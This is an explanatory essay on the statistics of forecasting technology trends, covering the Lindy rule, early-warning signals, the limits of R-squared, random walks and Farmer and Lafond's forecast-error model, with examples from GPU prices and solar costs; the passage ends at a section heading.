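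The estimate depends heavily on the version of the rule used. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that either the median or the mean of the remaining life can always equal the present age, but not both. Alexander says "on average" when he introduces the rule, then uses the median, which gives the 22% chance of the trend ending within two years. If the mean is to equal the age, the ratio 7/9 has to be squared. The chance of lasting two more years is then $(7/9)^2$, or 60%, and the chance of ending is 40%. The starting date also matters. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, and his own rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which could be more recent than either date.

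| Age of the trend | Version of the rule | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Median | 22% | 41% |
| 9 years | Median | 18% | 47% |
| 7 years | Mean | 40% | 17% |
| 2 years | Median | 50% | 17% |

Here, a trend ends when its shape changes in any way, so part of the 22% covers the possibility that growth speeds up.

The justification for the rule is also in dispute. Alexander asks the reader to imagine walking past a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. Arriving in the last hour of so long a wait would be a strange coincidence, so an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had used this kind of reasoning to predict how long various things would last, from Broadway plays to the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that it fails once the age is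 known. In any large group of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives, but a particular dog of twelve doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten that it would die before doubling its age, at odds that favoured Gott. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before doubling their age.

Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale. Alexander accepts nearly the same condition, since he reserves the rule for "true ignorance". Whether the rule applies to AI progress therefore depends on whether AI progress meets that condition. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect that the current pace of scaling can continue for another few years. That is a vague time scale, but on Caves's argument it should count for more than the age of the trend.

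Ord offers a better justification for the rule than the geyser. Suppose a trend has a constant but unknown yearly risk of ending. Each year it survives is evidence that the risk is low, so its expected remaining life rises even though the risk itself hasn't changed. If all risks up to some maximum are equally likely initially, the median version of the rule holds in the long run, which supports Alexander's 22%. Ord finds that the effect persists if the risk rises as a power of time but disappears if it rises exponentially, as people's risk of death does in old age. That exception could matter for exponential trends that need exponentially growing inputs. If the risk of ending is proportional to the money or electricity a trend consumes, and consumption doubles every year, then the trend's long history is no evidence that it will continue for long.

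None of these calculations uses R-squared. The figure for a seven-year-old trend is 22% whether its R-squared is 0.80 or 0.99. The age of a trend is at least some evidence of how long it will last, but an endless exponential and the early part of a logistic curve would both closely fit a straight line.

### Could the scatter change before growth does?

R-squared could give advance warning if the scatter around the line grew while growth was still normal. According to a theory that the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues did much to popularize, something like this happens before certain abrupt changes, such as a fish population collapsing or a clear lake turning murky.

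The theory concerns a system that sits near a stable state. Random shocks push it away and it drifts back. As it nears a tipping point, where the stable state disappears, the drift back gets slower, which researchers call critical slowing down. (The name refers to recovery from shocks and has nothing to do with a slowdown in growth.) *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, gives the equation for a small deviation $x$:

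$$dx = -\alpha x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of recovery and $\sigma\,dW$ stands for random shocks of typical size $\sigma$. The variance of $x$ settles at $\sigma^2/2\alpha$, and the correlation between readings a time $\tau$ apart is $e^{-\alpha\tau}$. If $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 1/4 per year, the variance quadruples and the correlation between readings a year apart rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Slower recovery thus makes the swings larger and each period's deviation more like the one before, a resemblance called serial correlation.

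If a growth trend's residuals behaved like this, R-squared could fall while growth was still normal. This happened in the five-year window when the noise doubled.

The record of such warnings is mixed even in the fields that developed them. The study of financial crashes found rising variability but no critical slowing down beforehand, as its full title states. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports this limitation in a kind of ecosystem often used to illustrate the theory. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a similarly negative result for the collapse of honey bee colonies.

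*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) notes that variance may not rise before a tipping point and that some kinds of sudden change may give no warning at all. Variance and serial correlation can even fall before a change. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which the range of stable conditions gets narrower and its sides steeper, so the system recovers faster from each shock and both measures drop.

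The warning signs also produce false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show the signs although they have no tipping point. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows by simulation that looking only at past disasters creates further false alarms. Its simulated population dies out if it drops below a threshold, and all conditions were held constant, so no tipping point was approaching. In 266 simulations the population collapsed anyway, by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and serial correlation were more likely to be rising than in the simulations as a whole. This is because a population can cross the threshold by chance only through a series of shocks in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery.

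A forecaster could easily make the same mistake with R-squared. If they collected technologies that had stalled and found that R-squared had often dipped beforehand, they would still need to know how often it dipped in technologies that kept growing. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a method that fits an explicit model of an approaching tipping point. It gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, but it requires knowing what kind of transition to expect.

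There is also a more basic reason to doubt that scatter would warn of a technology levelling off. The theory is about a system that hovers around a stable state and then leaves it abruptly, while a measure that saturates is gradually approaching a stable state. The logistic equation makes it possible to work out what happens to shocks on the way. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small deviation from the curve, in log units. From the growth-rate formula,

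$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = -k\,\frac{y}{L}\,\varepsilon.$$

The recovery rate is the starting growth rate times the share of the ceiling reached, so recovery gets faster as growth slows. For a measure that starts out doubling every year, half of a shock fades in about ten years when the measure is at 10% of its ceiling, in two years at the inflection point and in just over one year at 90%. If shocks stay the same size, scatter and serial correlation should therefore fall, which is the reverse of the classic warning. This change wouldn't come before the slowdown, because a rising share of the ceiling speeds up recovery and lowers the growth rate at the same time. Measurement errors, which account for much of the scatter in many technological records, wouldn't change.

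No study appears to have tested these warning signs on technological performance.

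## What else raises or lowers R-squared?

R-squared also depends on the length of the record, whether growth has sped up, which products the forecaster includes, and the scale and weights of the fit. Some of these can change R-squared more than halving the growth rate does.

### The length of the record

With yearly doubling and noise of 0.5 in natural logs, the expected R-squared was 0.80 for a five-year window and 0.94 for a ten-year one. For a twenty-year record it is 0.985, although the growth and the noise are the same throughout. The earlier formula for a noisy exponential explains why, if the noise $s$ and the slope $b$ are grouped together:

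$$R^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + 12\,\dfrac{(s/b)^2}{T^2}}$$

The ratio $s/b$ is the scatter in years, or how far a typical observation is ahead of or behind the trend. Here it is 0.5/0.693, or about nine months. R-squared depends on the ratio of this scatter to the length of the record, $T$.

R-squared therefore can't rank trends that have different growth rates or cover different periods. A measure that doubles every two years, with errors of 0.8, has an R-squared of 0.86 over twenty years. The five-year record above has a lower R-squared, 0.80, even though it grows twice as fast and a typical observation is off by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.2. Similarly, in Triulzi and Magee's data, solar panels (0.94) rank above 3D printing (0.92) because their record is 41 years long and that of 3D printing only 15. If the observations are evenly spaced, the formula puts a typical solar panel about three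 years off its trend and a typical 3D printer about 1.3 years, although the second figure is rough because it is based on only five points.

A longer record can raise R-squared even during a slowdown. Suppose the growth rate of the measure that doubles every year halves after ten years. The expected R-squared of the full record is 0.941 at the break, 0.953 two years later and 0.947 after ten years of slower growth. It never falls below its value at the break during those ten years.

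### Growth that speeds up

Acceleration lowers R-squared as much as an equal slowdown does, but the forecasts err in opposite directions. For example, two noise-free measures might each double ten times in ten years, one speeding up steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 doublings a year and the other slowing steadily from 1.5 to 0.5. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of either measure has a slope of one doubling a year and an R-squared of 0.984. If the growth rates keep changing at the same pace, the line's forecast three years later is about a seventh of the true value for the first measure and about seven times the true value for the second.

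Several well-known trends in computing turned out to bend upward. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, re-examined six series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers who collected the data had taken all six to be roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a more flexible curve:

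$$y = \bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr)^{1/\lambda}$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. Otherwise the growth rate at time $t$ is $\beta/(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t))$, so the doubling time is

$$\frac{0.693}{\beta}\,\bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr).$$

The doubling time changes by $0.693\,\lambda$ years per year. With a $\lambda$ of −0.05, a doubling time of 5 years in 1900 would have shrunk to about 1.5 years by 2000. In all six series, $\lambda$ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so doubling times had been getting shorter.

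R-squared would have been a poor guide to this. Nagy and colleagues also fitted an ordinary exponential, a double exponential (in which the growth rate grows exponentially) and a broken trend. The four curves nearly coincided over the historical data but diverged widely afterwards, and the researchers call goodness of fit alone "a dangerous criterion" for choosing between them. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model on how closely it fits, minus a penalty for each extra parameter. The broken trend scored better than the flexible curve in five of the six series, but by margins too small to decide between the two. They could rule out only the ordinary exponential.

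Acceleration does not guarantee further growth either. With a negative $\lambda$, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which is physically impossible, so growth must depart from the curve before then. Nagy and colleagues conclude that past trends may not be sustainable and caution that their fits may not predict the future.

The bend can also change direction. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes a 2001 study by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that computing performance had improved by an average of 55% a year since 1940. The rate was below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% after 1980. For the average to be 55%, growth in the 1940s and 1950s must have been close to 60% a year or faster. Growth therefore slowed for a long time and then recovered, yet a noise-free series with those three rates would have an R-squared of about 0.98.

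The next change may have been a slowdown. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends the twentieth-century acceleration and puts the current doubling time for computing per dollar at 0.93 years. A former chip designer commented that the last three 100-fold gains had taken 6, 9 and 11 years. That works out to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years, so by this count growth had been slowing since about 2003. The count rests on only four data points, but it shows the risk of assuming that an acceleration will last.

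### Series made only of records

Magee and colleagues, like Nagy and colleagues, keep only products that beat everything before them, so their series can only rise. If progress stops, no product sets a record, so the series gains no new points and its R-squared stays the same however long the stall lasts.

In the earlier example, a measure rose from 10 to 640 in six years with an R-squared of 0.992. If every later product scores about 600, then eight years later the series still consists of the same seven points, and the fit still gives a doubling time of one year.

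The remedy is to give each day the highest value reached so far. A day without a new record then counts as a day without progress.

| Years since the last record | R-squared, records only | Slope, records only | R-squared, best value carried forward | Slope, best value carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.992 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
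| 8 | 0.992 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

The stall now affects both numbers, and the slope changes sooner. The fourteen years contain about 5,000 daily values, but most repeat the previous day's value, so there are far fewer than 5,000 independent observations.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) applied this method to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. For every tenth day from 2007 to the start of 2020, it took the lowest launch price so far per unit of computing speed. This price fell by about 17% a year overall but had not fallen since 2017. A list of record lows would show that pause only as a gap after the last point. AI Impacts was right not to read too much into the pause, because the price had also been flat from early 2009 to 2011 before falling again. More recent figures suggest that the later pause ended too. Epoch AI's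 *Chip performance per dollar* puts growth from 2023 to 2025 at about 49% a year, although it averages over what buyers spent on each chip instead of tracking the cheapest one.

Carrying the best value forward reveals a stall but not a decline, because the best value so far never falls. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, for example, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) chose the top chips of each year by average speed at three levels of numerical precision and fitted an exponential to each level. For the highest precision, which matters more to scientific computing than to AI, they report growth of 41.2% a year. But speed at that precision peaked in 2022 and has fallen since. The newest chip, from 2025, is missing from the plotted trend because it has too few high-precision units to meet their threshold for inclusion. They explain this in the text, but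 the growth rate alone gives no sign of a decline. A list of records would have ended in 2022, and the best value so far would have stayed flat from then on.

### Raw values or logarithms

R-squared for the same fit can also differ greatly depending on whether the forecaster calculates it from the logarithms or from the raw values. For the measure that doubled every year for eight years and then stayed flat for two, R-squared is 0.97 on the logarithms. It is only 0.22 if the forecaster converts the fitted line back to raw values and compares it with the raw data. The line implies a final value of 545, but the actual value is 256, and that one miss makes up 87% of the squared error on the raw scale.

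R-squared calculated on the raw values is more sensitive to a recent stall, but also to a single bad reading. If the measure had doubled every year for ten years but the final reading had been half its correct value, R-squared would be 0.99 on the logarithms and 0.74 on the raw values.

R-squared depends on the formula and the scale used to calculate it. *The Pitfalls of R-squared* summarizes a 1985 paper by Tarald Kvålseth, who compared eight formulas for R-squared and proposed a ninth. The formulas agree for an ordinary straight line with an intercept but can diverge widely for other models. Scott and Wild (1991), in *Transformations and R^2*, give a real example of two models that are the same for all practical purposes but have very different R-squared values on their transformed scales. The University of Auckland warns that the R-squared Excel prints beside an exponential curve is calculated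 from the logarithms of the data, although the chart may show raw values.

R-squared also depends on whether it is calculated on logarithms or raw values. With logarithms, it depends on percentage errors and weights every year equally, while with raw values it depends on absolute errors, nearly all of which come from the last few years if growth has been fast. Logarithms are better for a forecaster interested in growth rates.

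The choice of scale matters most when R-squared decides between two kinds of growth. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) calculated an index of knowledge from the citations among 213 million publications and fitted both a straight line and an exponential to it. The straight line did better on all three of their measures, which were R-squared, BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters less than BIC does.

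This comparison puts the exponential at a disadvantage. Kang and colleagues fitted it to the logarithms but converted its scores to the original scale, where the straight line had been fitted to minimize errors directly. R-universe's *Package 'kvr2'* reproduces six example figures from Kvålseth's 1985 paper that give an idea of the size of this disadvantage: 15, 37, 52, 59, 83 and 92.

| Curve | Fitted to | R-squared on raw values |
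|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Raw values | 0.98 |
| Exponential | Logarithms | 0.85 |
| Exponential | Raw values | 0.93 |

The straight line fits better either way here, but a disadvantage of 0.08 could change the result when two curves fit almost equally well. The agreement among R-squared, AIC and BIC may also be weaker evidence than it seems. A straight line and an exponential both have two parameters, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally. If all three scores are calculated from errors on the original scale, AIC and BIC must choose the same curve as R-squared. Kang and colleagues also fitted the curves to the first 70% of the data and extended them over the last 30%, which is a better test because the curves weren't fitted to those years.

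Linear growth is a slowdown on a log scale, since a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. This barely lowers R-squared on the logarithms. A noise-free measure that doubles in a straight line has a log-linear R-squared of 0.992, although its growth rate has halved by the end. If it rises tenfold in a straight line, R-squared is still 0.93. AI Impacts found that the prices at which shops actually sold GPUs fitted both a linear and an exponential trend fairly well from 2011 to 2020. Prices per unit of speed fell only three- to fourfold in that time, so an exponential would have had an R-squared of about 0.98 even if the fall had been perfectly linear. AI Impacts chose the exponential because earlier progress had been exponential, which is a reasonable assumption, but the fit could not confirm it.

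### A dispute over weights

An ordinary log-linear fit gives every point the same weight. In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, estimated that the GPU computing speed a dollar buys doubles every 1.5 years. It fitted a line to the logarithms but weighted each point by the square root of its value, because the data did not look straight to its researchers on a log scale. With this weighting, if the measure rises 10,000-fold, the last point counts 100 times as much as the first.

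A critic objected that errors in such data tend to grow in proportion to the measure, so taking logarithms already makes the errors in old and new points similar in size. The critic thought the unweighted line looked like a good fit and suggested that anyone who disagreed should change the model, either by adding a parameter for a gradual slowdown or by joining two exponentials at a break.

This is good advice because weighting hides a bend without measuring it. In the example of eight years of doubling and two flat years, square-root weights lower the slope from 0.87 to 0.76 doublings a year and R-squared from 0.97 to 0.91. The weighted slope is closer to the current growth rate of zero, but it still mixes two rates.

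Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* later combined the Median Group's data with a larger set and fitted an unweighted line to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. At that rate, price-performance improves 17-fold in a decade, compared with a hundredfold at the Median Group's rate. Weighting does not explain the whole difference, because Epoch AI also dropped GPUs from before 2006, whose speeds it could not verify, and found errors in the Median Group's estimates, which the Median Group then corrected. The result also depended on which GPUs were included. The doubling time was 2.95 years when Epoch AI used only the best GPU of each month.

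### Telling the causes apart

The slope of the fit and the order of the residuals distinguish most of these causes from a slowdown. The table compares each case with a steady exponential fitted to the logarithms of all products.

| Cause | R-squared | Fitted slope | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Falls a little, or rises more slowly as the record lengthens | Falls | Below the line at first, then above, then below |
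| Acceleration | Falls a little, or rises more slowly as the record lengthens | Rises | Above the line at first, then below, then above |
| Longer record, same growth | Rises | Same | No pattern, same size |
| More noise | Falls | Same on average | No pattern, larger |
| Records only, during a stall | Frozen | Frozen | No new ones |
| Best value carried forward, during a stall | Falls | Falls | Drop further and further below the line at the end |
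| Same fit scored on raw values | Depends mostly on the last few points | Same | Usually largest at the end |
| More weight on recent points, after a slowdown | Usually falls | Closer to the recent growth rate | Smaller at the end, larger at the start |

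## What goes wrong when errors persist from one observation to the next?

The standard errors and ranges so far assume that each observation's error is independent of the one before. But suppose a chipmaker brings out an unusually good design, which puts performance 20% above the trend. Its next chips reuse most of that design, so performance is still above the trend a year later, and the advantage shrinks only as the rest of the industry catches up. If it shrinks by 30% a year, this one lucky event produces four positive residuals in a row, of 0.18, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.06 in natural logs.

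Errors that persist from one observation to the next are serially correlated, but an ordinary regression treats each residual as separate evidence. With 20 yearly observations and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring errors, the estimated slope varies about 1.9 times as much as it would with independent errors of the same size. This makes it slightly less precise than an estimate from four independent observations spread evenly over the same period. The fitted line also follows some of the slow swings in the errors, which makes the residuals too small. Together, these effects make the reported standard error too small by a factor of about 2.3, so a 95% confidence interval contains the true slope only about 60% of the time.

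Taking readings more often doesn't solve this. Granger and Newbold (1974) point out in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that when neighbouring values are highly correlated, adding one more observation to a sample of twenty adds very little information.

The usual check is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares the changes in the residuals $e_t$ with the residuals themselves:

$$d = \frac{\sum (e_t - e_{t-1})^2}{\sum e_t^2}$$

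The Durbin–Watson statistic, $d$, is near 2 if the residuals have no serial correlation and near 0 if each one closely resembles the last. For the seven-point example at the start, $d$ is 2.96, so there is no sign of runs. For the measure that doubled for eight years and then stayed flat for two, $d$ is 0.69, although that series contains no random shocks. A low value therefore indicates that a straight line with independent errors is the wrong model, but it can't distinguish a bend from persistent shocks.

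### A fixed line or a random walk

In the chip example, the advantage eventually disappears and performance returns to a fixed line. At the other extreme, shocks never fade. The simplest model of this kind is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the measure, $\mu$ is the drift, or average yearly growth, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Adding up the yearly changes gives

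$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i.$$

A fixed line with independent errors has the same first two terms, but its last term is only the current year's error. In the random walk, the last term is the sum of all shocks so far.

The two models give different forecasts after a bad year. If the measure follows a fixed line, it should grow unusually fast until it has caught up, whereas in a random walk it should grow at the normal rate from its new, lower level. In the example of eight years of doubling and two flat years, extending the fitted line by two years gave about seven times the present value. A random walk with drift starts from the last observation and adds the average growth of 0.8 doublings a year, which gives about three times the present value. That is still too high if growth has stopped, but it doesn't include any catch-up growth.

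The models also differ in how far ahead a forecaster can predict. The next table gives the factor by which a forecast is typically off (one standard deviation), assuming yearly doubling, eleven yearly readings, and random errors or shocks of 0.5 in natural logs.

| Years ahead | Fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 9.4 |

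Both kinds of series have an average R-squared of about 0.96 over the eleven readings, so R-squared gives no warning of the difference.

Short records make it hard to tell which model is right. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) regressed the logarithm of cost on the logarithm of cumulative production for 51 products and technologies. In about half the cases, the Durbin–Watson statistic was lower than R-squared, a common warning sign of a misleading fit. Other tests also generally favoured a model in which shocks accumulate, but Lafond and colleagues caution that such tests are unreliable in small samples.

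Real technologies probably mix the two. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) studied how far each country's solar and wind power costs deviate from global costs. Deviations in "balance of system" costs, which cover all of the initial investment except the panels or turbines, fade over about five to seven years. Deviations in other components, such as financing, last longer.

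### Fitting a straight line to a random walk

A random walk without drift has no tendency to rise or fall, but a straight line often appears to fit it well. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing such a series on time gives an R-squared of around 0.44, whatever its length. A direct calculation for very long series gives a similar average of 0.43. Shocks accumulate, so a random walk usually ends some distance from where it began, and a sloping line accounts for part of that distance.

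With drift, R-squared tends to 1 as the record gets longer. Over $n$ years, the drift contributes about $\mu^2n^2/12$ to the variance of the logarithms, while the variance left around the fitted line averages about $K^2n/15$. The first grows faster, so the unexplained share of the variance shrinks towards zero. Even so, the distance between the series and any fixed line keeps growing.

A high R-squared is little evidence that something pulls a technology back to its trend line, because a random walk can produce one too. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.15. A random walk with those values would have an average R-squared of about 0.94 over 34 yearly observations, the same as Triulzi and Magee's figure for solar panels.

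The t-statistic is no more reliable. Granger and Newbold generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one on the other. In 100 trials, the relationship was "significant" by the usual test about three-quarters of the time instead of 5%. They estimated that the reported standard error was too small by a factor of 5.6, so a t-statistic would have to exceed about 11.2, not 2, to count as significant. When they used the changes in each series instead of the levels, the false findings fell to 8% and the average R-squared fell from 0.26 to 0.004.

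Regressing a series on time can mislead in the same way. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, showed that standard F tests can't adequately distinguish a real time trend from a random walk, whereas the Durbin–Watson statistic is informative. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, explain that when there is no real trend, the t-statistic in such a regression grows with the square root of the number of observations, so quadrupling the observations typically doubles it.

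Corrected standard errors help only partly. Phillips and colleagues show that a widely used correction for serial correlation slows the growth of the t-statistic but doesn't stop it. A newer correction controls false findings when the fitted curve has few terms and the forecaster uses special cut-offs. But false findings return as the number of terms grows, which is a reason to be wary of fitting a trend with many bends.

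Phillips had argued in an earlier paper, *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, that such regressions can be valid descriptions, because functions of time can represent the path a random walk has taken. That is a fair defence of using a fitted line to summarise the past. The line doesn't help a forecaster, though, because its slope depends on the particular shocks that occurred, and future shocks will be different.

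### Bad luck or a slowdown?

Fitting a line to a random walk tends to leave residuals that form one long wave. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, found that the apparent cycle is strongest at a period of 0.83 times the sample length. The residuals can therefore easily start below the line, rise above it and fall below it again, as they do when growth slows. By symmetry, shocks produce the opposite pattern, that of an acceleration, just as often. The order of the residuals distinguishes a slowdown from independent noise, but not from persistent shocks.

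Suppose a measure follows a random walk with a drift of one doubling a year and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 in its natural logarithm. Over two years, the logarithm should rise by 1.39, with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. In about one two-year period in six, the logarithm will rise less than half as much as expected, although the drift hasn't changed. The measure won't catch up afterwards, so the chart will permanently show a bend.

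The opposite mistake, missing a real slowdown, is equally likely. If the drift halves, the expected rise over two years is 0.69, but in about one case in six random shocks will lift growth to the old rate or higher. Waiting longer reduces both risks, because the shortfall from a slowdown grows in proportion to time, while the typical sum of shocks grows only with the square root of time.

### Farmer and Lafond's model

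To judge whether a shortfall is unusual, a forecaster needs to know how large forecast errors normally are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the random walk with drift and tested the result on 53 technologies. They measure technologies by cost or price, so progress means a negative drift.

They estimate the drift as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. When the changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

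$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t-y_{t-m}}{m}.$$

The estimate therefore depends only on the first and last observations. These are enough in a random walk, because the last observation already contains every shock so far. The least-squares slope, which uses all the points, has a variance about 20% larger in a long record. But if much of the scatter comes from measurement error, relying on two points is risky.

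The volatility $K$ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes:

$$\hat K^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=t-m}^{t-1}\bigl[(y_{i+1}-y_i)-\hat\mu\bigr]^2$$

The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t+\hat\mu\tau$. Subtracting it from the actual outcome leaves two sources of error:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

- The future shocks are independent and each has variance $K^2$, so their sum has variance $K^2\tau$.
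- The estimated drift is an average of $m$ changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. Multiplying the drift by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$, which gives $K^2\tau^2/m$.
- Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up.

The variance of the forecast error is therefore

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term is larger when the forecast horizon $\tau$ is shorter than the period $m$ covered by the data. The two terms are equal at $\tau=m$, and at longer horizons most of the error comes from not knowing the drift. Because $K$ is also an estimate, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, measured in units of $\hat K^2$, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. This doubles it with five yearly changes but adds only about 7% with 33.

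### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost records, most from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The records cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing, and many are only 15 or 20 years long. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

They then tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, each up to 20 years ahead and based on only the latest six years of data ($m=5$). They divided each error by the estimated volatility so they could pool fast and slow technologies. Because forecasts from overlapping periods aren't independent, they also simulated many artificial copies of the whole dataset to see how much the results would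 vary by chance.

Errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as $\tau+\tau^2/m$ predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as in the simple model. Using more history reduced the errors, and the longest window in the main test, 16 yearly changes, gave the smallest. This is expected if growth rates were fairly stable, since older data would otherwise make forecasts worse. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of the technologies they studied changed trend, but conclude that these breaks weren't large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

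The result is less reassuring for a forecaster worried about slowdowns because actual progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than predicted, with some statistical evidence of this bias beyond 11 years. Farmer and Lafond also chose the 53 technologies using their full records, so their sample could exclude a technology that improved for a while and then got more expensive. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known to exclude it, and should expect somewhat larger errors.

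### The correction for autocorrelation

To account for the larger errors, Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

$$y_t-y_{t-1} = \mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1}$$

The $v_t$ are independent shocks with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\theta$ is the share that carries over. The variance of a yearly change is now $K^2=(1+\theta^2)\sigma^2$. If the forecaster still uses the simple forecast, the variance of its error becomes

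$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2-\frac{2\theta}{m}\right)A-2\theta\right],$$

where $A$ stands for $\tau+\tau^2/m$. Setting $\theta$ to zero gives back the original formula, $K^2A$. Farmer and Lafond found that a $\theta$ of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. With that value, the correction multiplies the variance by about 1.9 for long forecasts from long records, but hardly changes it for forecasts one year ahead. In the earlier example, the chance that two-year growth falls below half its expected value by luck alone rises from about one in six to one in five.

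Farmer and Lafond chose the value of 0.63 to fit the errors, so it is partly a fudge factor. Estimates from the individual cost records average about 0.25, which they tested and rejected as too low to explain the errors. These estimates may be poor because the records are short. But lasting changes in growth rates would also make the errors larger, and a high $\theta$ could partly compensate for such changes. Farmer and Lafond say they can't determine whether the model is correctly specified.

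Their forecast for solar panels shows the effect of the correction. In 2013, panels cost $0.82 per watt. With a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes, the central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15. The simple formula gives only a 1% to 2% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013, while the corrected formula gives about 5%. The same forecast implies $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual figure at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, which is well within the expected range, although one success is weak evidence for the method.

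### Faster technologies are more volatile

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger yearly shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the best straight line is

$$K = 0.02+0.76\,|\mu|.$$

The next table gives some of their estimates. The last column divides volatility by the rate of improvement to give the size of a typical shock in months of normal progress.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Volatility | Shock in months of progress |
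|---|---|---|---|
| Polyvinyl chloride | 0.07 | 0.06 | 10 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 18 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 10 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 7 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 12 |

Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected faster-improving technologies to fluctuate more. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations. The way they selected technologies probably exaggerates the pattern, because a technology with slow progress and large shocks rarely passes a test for significant improvement. They excluded corn, for example, which got about 2% cheaper a year with a volatility of 0.17, about five times what the line predicts.

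If the relationship holds, rapid growth doesn't make a slowdown much easier to notice. When the growth rate halves, a fast technology falls further below its old trend each year than a slow one does, but its shocks are larger by nearly the same proportion.

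## Which methods detect a slowdown better, and how soon?

Random shocks can hide a slowdown for years, but some methods find one sooner than others. An invented series with a known slowdown allows a comparison. Its underlying trend grows by 0.40 a year in natural logs through year 13, doubling about every 21 months, and by 0.20 a year after that. Each yearly reading has an independent random error of about 0.2. The logarithms of the readings for years 0 to 16 are 0.16, 0.48, 0.60, 1.14, 1.88, 2.12, 2.16, 2.50, 3.42, 3.64, 3.84, 4.66, 4.70, 5.28, 5.52, 5.46 and 5.96.

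In year 16 the forecaster has three readings from the slower period. R-squared doesn't show the slowdown, since it is 0.987, the same as in year 13.

### Counting points below the line

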